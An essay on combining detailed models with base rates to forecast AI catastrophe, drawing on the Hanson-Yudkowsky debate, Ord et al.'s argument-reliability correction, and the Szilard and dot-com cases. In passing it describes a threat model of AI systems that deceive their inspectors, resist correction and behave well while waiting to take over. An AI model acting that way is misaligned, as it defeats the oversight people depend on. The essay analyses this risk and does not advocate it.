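Yudkowsky proposed a way to choose between a detailed model and a base rate in his 2008 debate with Hanson, published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). He argued that if people know every part of a system precisely, as with the first Moon rocket, they can calculate a result that nobody has seen before. If the new case belongs to a group of similar cases, they should use the base rate. If the causes have changed, he recommended a "weak inside view", which means reasoning about causes but drawing only loose conclusions, and only where the arguments strongly favor one side.

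Yudkowsky distrusted anyone who extended a trend after its cause had changed. His example was Moore's law, the trend for the number of transistors on a chip to double about every two years. Human engineers produce that trend. If minds running a million times faster took over the engineering, he would expect faster progress, but he wouldn't say how much faster or what shape the curve would take.

Hanson replied that it is "way too easy" to invent new mechanisms and theories, so people should test an idea on familiar cases before applying it to distant ones. For example, someone who explains the voids in the universe by a new kind of matter should look for some of that matter nearby. Hanson relied on concepts from the economics of growth, which he said thousands of researchers had tested over decades, whereas Yudkowsky had developed many of his concepts himself.

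Hanson also tested the idea of self-improvement against a similar case. Douglas Engelbart's team, which showed the public the computer mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968, set out to build tools that would help it build better tools. It lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed without overtaking anyone. Yudkowsky found the comparison with AI flabbergasting. It does seem loose, since Engelbart's tools didn't redesign the brains of the people using them.

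Yudkowsky's better answer to the general point was that past data usually fit several theories at once. The figures behind Moore's law fit theories that attribute progress to the passage of time, to rising investment or to the work of human researchers, and these theories lead to different predictions once computers do the research. He also asked which theories, tested before humans existed, would have predicted what human intelligence would do. Hanson conceded that an observer at that time might not have had enough evidence. When Hanson offered his own growth model as an example of good practice, Yudkowsky noticed that it left out minds faster than human ones. Such a model can be untested even if its equations are standard, because someone may be applying them to a new subject.

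Both men's forecasts have fared poorly since then. Hanson guessed that computer emulations of human brains would arrive before AI that people programmed directly, but language models came instead, and they are neither. Yudkowsky thought it less likely that programmers would push an AI fairly smoothly up to average human ability without the AI improving itself, and said that this would count against him to some degree. Language models improved in much that way until at least 2025. These forecasts were about how AI would develop rather than whether it would be safe, but they are a reason not to trust either method completely.

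### Two ways to do the sum

One way to combine a base rate with an argument is to treat the argument as evidence. Suppose the base rate for a danger is 2%, or odds of 1 to 49. If the argument is ten times as likely to appear when the danger is real as when it isn't, the odds become 10 to 49, a probability of about 17%.

A factor of ten is hard to justify. If mechanisms are as easy to invent as Hanson says, people would produce persuasive arguments for doom even if AI were safe. Suppose they produce one for 90% of real dangers and 45% of imaginary ones. Hearing the argument then only doubles the odds, which raises a 2% probability to about 4%. A surprising prediction that came true would justify a larger factor, but the model has produced few of those so far.

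The other way is to ask how likely the model is to be right. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) did this in *Probing the Improbable* for scientific reports that put the chance of a disaster very low. Such a report's estimate assumes that its argument is sound. Suppose the estimate is one in a billion. If there is a one in a thousand chance that the argument is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of disaster if it is, the overall chance of disaster is just over one in a million.

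The correction matters most for the smallest probabilities, because nobody's reasoning is reliable enough to support a figure as small as 10⁻⁴⁰. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of probabilities below that at an Oxford conference on catastrophic risks.

For AI, the formula can be written as

P = w·m + (1 − w)·b,

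where w is the forecaster's trust in the model, m is the probability the model gives and b is the base rate she would use without it. With w = 0.3, m = 0.95 and b = 0.02, the overall probability is about 30%. By the first method, moving from 2% to 30% takes evidence about 21 times likelier if the danger is real, so someone who gives the model 30% trust should ask whether the case for it is that strong. She should use one method or the other, because raising the odds for an argument and then mixing in its conclusion counts it twice.

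Ord and his co-authors looked for evidence of how often careful work goes wrong. They cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if all received the scrutiny given to papers in top journals, and they treat this as a lower bound on the rate of serious errors. Hospital staff get the dose wrong in about 1–2% of cases, although the arithmetic is simple and lives depend on it. A safety analysis for a particle collider at Brookhaven needed about 30 steps. Even a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step would make the chance of a mistake about 0.3%, far above the calculated risk of less than 2 in a billion a year. Critics found a gap in the analysis after the collider had been running for five years.

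These examples come from medicine and physics, where people can check most of the steps. The pessimists' argument has steps that nobody has been able to test, so the chance that it contains a serious flaw must be well above 1%.

### What very high and very low estimates require

Ord and colleagues point out that doubt about an argument lowers a very high estimate just as it raises a very low one. If the model gives 99% and the base rate is 2%, an overall estimate of 95% requires about 96% trust in the model.

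An extremely low estimate requires just as much confidence. If the model's estimate is 95%, someone whose overall estimate is 0.1% can give the model at most about a 0.1% chance of being right, even if they assume there is no risk when it is wrong. They could reach 0.1% by giving each of the pessimists' five steps a 25% chance, or by being almost certain that one of them is false. The median sceptic in the eight-week adversarial collaboration gave a similar estimate, 0.12%.

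The sceptic can partly avoid this problem by lowering m. She might accept that training produces unwanted goals and still expect people to catch nearly all the dangerous systems. If the model then implies only a 10% chance of catastrophe, she can give the model 1% trust and keep her estimate at 0.1%. But she then needs evidence that people will respond that well.

The table shows the overall probability for a model that gives 95%.

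| Trust in the model | Base rate 0.1% | Base rate 2% | Base rate 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.0% | 2.9% | 10.9% |
| 10% | 9.6% | 11.3% | 18.5% |
| 30% | 28.6% | 29.9% | 35.5% |
| 60% | 57.0% | 57.8% | 61.0% |
| 90% | 85.5% | 85.7% | 86.5% |

Once trust in the pessimists' argument reaches about 30%, the base rate hardly matters and the estimate is close to the level of trust. Two people who report estimates of 30% and 90% mostly disagree about how reliable that argument is.

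### Objections to the arithmetic

Nobody knows the base rate, but this uncertainty is mainly a problem for optimists, who rely on the base rate more. Estimates from Freitas-Groff's reference classes range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6. Across that range, the answer moves only from 29% to 40% for someone who gives the model 30% trust, but from 1% to 17% for someone who gives it 1%.

The formula also assumes that if the model is wrong, the risk falls back to the base rate, but it may be higher or lower. In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test expected an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model left out a reaction involving one form of lithium. Fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. A pessimist can likewise argue for a higher b because AI might be dangerous for reasons nobody has thought of. An optimist can argue for a lower b because whatever refutes the model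 might also show that AI is unusually easy to control.

I expect the most important objection in practice to be that the two views share evidence. Human evolution is part of the pessimists' model, and it also supplies the highest estimates in the species class. Suppose the pessimists' evidence is ten times likelier if AI is dangerous than if it isn't, with evolution contributing a factor of 4 and everything else a factor of 2.5. If the 2% base rate already reflects what humans did to other species, only the 2.5 should count, and the probability of danger is about 5% instead of 17%. Optimists can also double-count, by treating the failures that developers corrected in 2026 both as part of a record of successful trial and error and as separate evidence against the pessimists' model.

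### Rutherford and Szilard

In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the time, told a British audience that anyone who expected to use atomic energy with the means then available was talking "moonshine". *England 1933* (1967), a draft of Leo Szilard's memoirs, describes how Szilard was pondering the remark while walking through London when he suddenly saw how a chain reaction might work.

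Adams (2013) notes in *Anniversary* that Rutherford's talk was about breaking up nuclei with accelerated protons. A nucleus repels protons, so each hit takes a great deal of energy. It doesn't repel neutrons, which James Chadwick had discovered the year before. If some element released two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, each reaction could start two more. Rutherford was right about protons, but his reasons didn't apply to a neutron chain reaction.

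Szilard didn't know which element would work. In his reminiscences in *The Intellectual Migration*, he recalls testing indium, finding nothing useful and giving up. On 21 December 1938 he wrote to the British Admiralty to withdraw his patent. Within weeks he learned that uranium splits when it absorbs a neutron. He reasoned that the fragments would have too many neutrons for their charge and must release some, so he reinstated the patent.

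Enrico Fermi, who had thought of the same possibility, put it at about 10%. Szilard borrowed $2,000 and rented a gram of radium, and in March 1939 he and Walter Zinn detected the neutrons in one afternoon. Fermi then detected them too, with a different experiment. But Szilard, Fermi and a colleague wrongly concluded that a chain reaction would work in uranium and water, and another physicist, George Placzek, had to explain why it wouldn't. Szilard turned to graphite, and the first reactor ran in December 1942.

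In 1933 a forecaster could reasonably have given Szilard's idea of a nuclear chain reaction a few per cent chance of working, since it depended on an element that nobody had found. By January 1939 it depended mostly on one fact that physicists could measure. Szilard's confidence rose and fell with the evidence, and that seems a better lesson to draw from his case than that lone thinkers beat authorities. Because he turned out to be right, people remember him better than the inventors whose mechanisms failed.

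### Chips and dot-coms

A known mechanism can also end a long trend. *Model Combination and Adjustment* (Muehlhauser 2013) gives the example of the speed at which a computer chip can carry out operations one after another. This speed rose for decades, across several kinds of hardware, then stopped rising in about 2004 because of the heat and energy use of faster chips. Muehlhauser thinks someone who understood the physics could have foreseen this.

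A reader suspected hindsight, so a researcher checked the chip industry's old planning reports. In them, engineers had warned of problems without known solutions that might halt progress between 2003 and 2005. But the researcher found nobody who had predicted that progress *would* halt, and the engineers kept setting much higher speed targets until 2007. They understood the mechanism and roughly when it would matter, yet their targets still followed the trend.

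Many investors in the late 1990s made the opposite mistake of thinking that the old rules for valuing companies no longer applied to internet businesses. Hanson used this example when he warned against excuses for treating a new case as an exception. The Nasdaq share index, which included many of these businesses, fell by about 78% between March 2000 and October 2002. The investors were right that the internet would change commerce, but companies still had to earn more than they spent, and thousands of earlier start-ups had shown how often new companies fail to do that.

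In his debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky claimed that a self-improving AI would either stall or race ahead. Hanson replied by imagining a company defending a forecast of explosive growth. The company tries many models of demand, finds that nearly all predict either slow or explosive growth, and argues that even a 0.1% chance of explosive growth justifies the investment. Hanson answered that very few million-dollar investments have ever made billions, and that new ventures rarely lack a coherent story. Counting how many models lead to an outcome doesn't show how likely the outcome is.

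### Applying the conditions to AI

The cases suggest some conditions to check before letting a model override a base rate.

| Condition | Szilard in 1939 | Dot-com investors | The pessimists' model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Something has changed that directly affects the outcome | Yes, neutrons and then fission | No, companies still needed profits | Yes, for systems that can resist correction |
| The model's parts have worked elsewhere | Yes, in nuclear physics | For the technology, but not the profits | Some of them |
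| Few steps remain untested | Mainly one | Several | Several |
| People can test the main step soon | Yes, in an afternoon | Yes, within a few years | Only in weaker systems |
| Informed doubters have checked it | Yes, Fermi confirmed it | Some, and many doubted it | Yes, and they still disagree |

On the first condition, the pessimists have a strong case for AI systems that might deceive their inspectors, which boilers never did, but a weak case for accidents, misuse and clumsy cheating.

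The pessimists' argument only partly meets Hanson's demand for ideas that have worked elsewhere. Researchers have seen training reward behaviour that nobody wanted, and people and institutions gather resources in pursuit of many different goals. But no experiment has shown a system behaving well for years while it waits for a chance to take over. This is the most important step in the argument, and nobody can test it safely in the way that Szilard could measure his missing fact.

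The last condition counts somewhat against the pessimists, because well-informed sceptics spent weeks on the pessimists' arguments and hardly changed their minds. Fermi had also been doubtful, but an experiment could settle the question for him, and no such experiment was available to the sceptics.

Yudkowsky's own method also limits how precise his conclusions can be. A weak inside view can support loose claims such as "Training tends to produce goals that developers didn't choose", but a 99% chance of catastrophe seems to go beyond what it can support. He could answer that a loose claim can still be a confident one, as when he wrote that he would be "downright indignant" if engineers thinking a million times faster made slower progress. But that prediction depends on a single causal step, compared with at least five for the argument for catastrophe.

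Taken together, the conditions don't justify trust anywhere near 96%, or anywhere near 0.1%. They leave a wide range in between.

### Arguing up or arguing down

Ben Garfinkel, who studies the governance of AI, noticed that people who discuss AI risk start with very different estimates of it. Some seem to start near 50% and wait for evidence to lower their estimate. They ask how the world would look different if AI *weren't* going to kill everyone. Others, including Garfinkel, start with a low estimate and need arguments to raise it.

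When the evidence is strong, a person's initial estimate of a risk hardly matters. If the evidence is a thousand times more likely when the risk is negligible, someone who starts at 50% ends at 0.1% and someone who starts at 2% ends at 0.002%, and neither will worry much. But if the evidence is only twice as likely when the danger is real, the first person ends at 67% and the second at 4%. Garfinkel contrasts AI with climate change, for which researchers have fairly reliable models and a record of past temperature changes. For AI, they have loose analogies, abstract arguments and evidence from current systems that may be very different from future ones, so people's estimates stay close to where they began.

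A 50% starting estimate for catastrophe depends on dividing the possibilities into two, one bad and one good. Someone who lists extinction, permanent loss of control and safety as equally likely starts at 67%, while someone who lists one bad outcome and three good ones starts at 25%. Starting low because "doomsday stories are usually false" relies on a hunch until somebody counts the stories. I find a low start easier to defend for a detailed story, where every added detail could be wrong, than for the broad claim that people might lose control to something more capable than they are.

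Garfinkel also describes a selection effect. He thinks that when people first hear of a possible threat to human survival, they might reasonably give it a 10% chance and be about 90% confident that a much clearer understanding would make them less worried. They then come to understand the risks that are easy to analyse and stay worried about the rest, so the risk they worry about most may simply be the hardest to analyse.

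This doesn't mean they should worry less about AI now. Suppose a clearer understanding would lower the estimate to 1% in nine cases out of ten and raise it to 91% in the tenth. The average is still 10%, so someone who drops to 1% in advance because that is the most likely result ignores the tenth case. Garfinkel draws much the same conclusion and thinks it can be rational to focus on AI even if the effort will probably look misguided afterwards.

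Szilard recalled a similar disagreement from 1939. He and Fermi both wanted to be conservative. To Fermi this meant playing down the possibility of a chain reaction, and to Szilard it meant assuming one would happen and taking precautions. When Fermi called 10% a remote possibility, the physicist Isidor Rabi didn't dispute the number but objected that it wasn't remote "if it means that we may die of it". The stakes can justify precautions against a 10% risk, so being careful doesn't require starting from a higher probability.

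### Using several models at once

Muehlhauser proposed combining several models and several base rates, weighting them by relevance, and then adjusting the result if there is good reason to. Someone choosing a restaurant might combine online reviews, a friend's opinion and her liking for Asian food. If she then eats a fruit that makes sour things taste sweet for an hour, she should adjust her forecast of how much she will enjoy the meal. The adjustment is safe because she knows how the fruit works and none of her other sources reflected it.

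He also suggested that people say "an outside view" instead of "the outside view", so that nobody treats one reference class as the only one. This would answer Yudkowsky's complaint that forecasters who pick a single class claim to know too much. It would also make reference class tennis less tempting, because nobody would have to prove that their class is the right one. But adding classes helps only if they are good. *Multitudinous outside views*, a later essay that acknowledges Muehlhauser's, objects to people using a class that doesn't work just because they can't find a better one.

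People don't combine models well by instinct. In the experiments in *Weighting Competing Models* (Aina and Schneider, 2025), participants saw data that several models could explain. The most common approach was to put full weight on the model that fitted best. Participants often became more certain whatever the data showed. Writing down a weight for each model makes this mistake harder to make.

Here is an invented example for AI, which ignores differences in how each source defines catastrophe.

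| Source | Weight | Probability | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier inventions | 45% | 4% | 1.8 points |
| More capable species | 15% | 7% | 1.1 points |
| Carlsmith's 2021 premises, if such systems are feasible | 20% | 8% | 1.6 points |
| The pessimists' model | 20% | 95% | 19 points |

The total is about 23%, and the pessimists' model accounts for four fifths of it. If that model's weight falls to 5% and the other weights grow in proportion, the total falls to about 10%. So even with more sources, we still have to decide how far to trust that one model. Karnofsky (2014) worked through a calculation of this kind in *Worked example of the framework used in "Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty"* and called it highly oversimplified, because most real decisions draw on many models that are hard to formalise.

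The table is also built on the assumption that only one of the sources is right. A reader of Muehlhauser's essay pointed to research in which a standard method of averaging models did poorly because it relied on the same assumption, and did better once it allowed for mixtures of models. AI could resemble an ordinary technology in most of its failures and a new species in a few. A forecaster would then do better to judge which source fits each failure than to apply the same weights to all of them.

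On many questions, the detailed model and the base rate won't conflict. A reader of *Making decisions using multiple worldviews* argued that in most situations at most one worldview makes a strong claim, and that real conflicts are rare and mostly arise in conditions unlike today's. The record of earlier software is a reasonable guide to whether next year's coding assistant will delete someone's files, and the pessimists' model predicts little about it. The two do conflict over a system that could take control from people, and neither has been tested on such a system.
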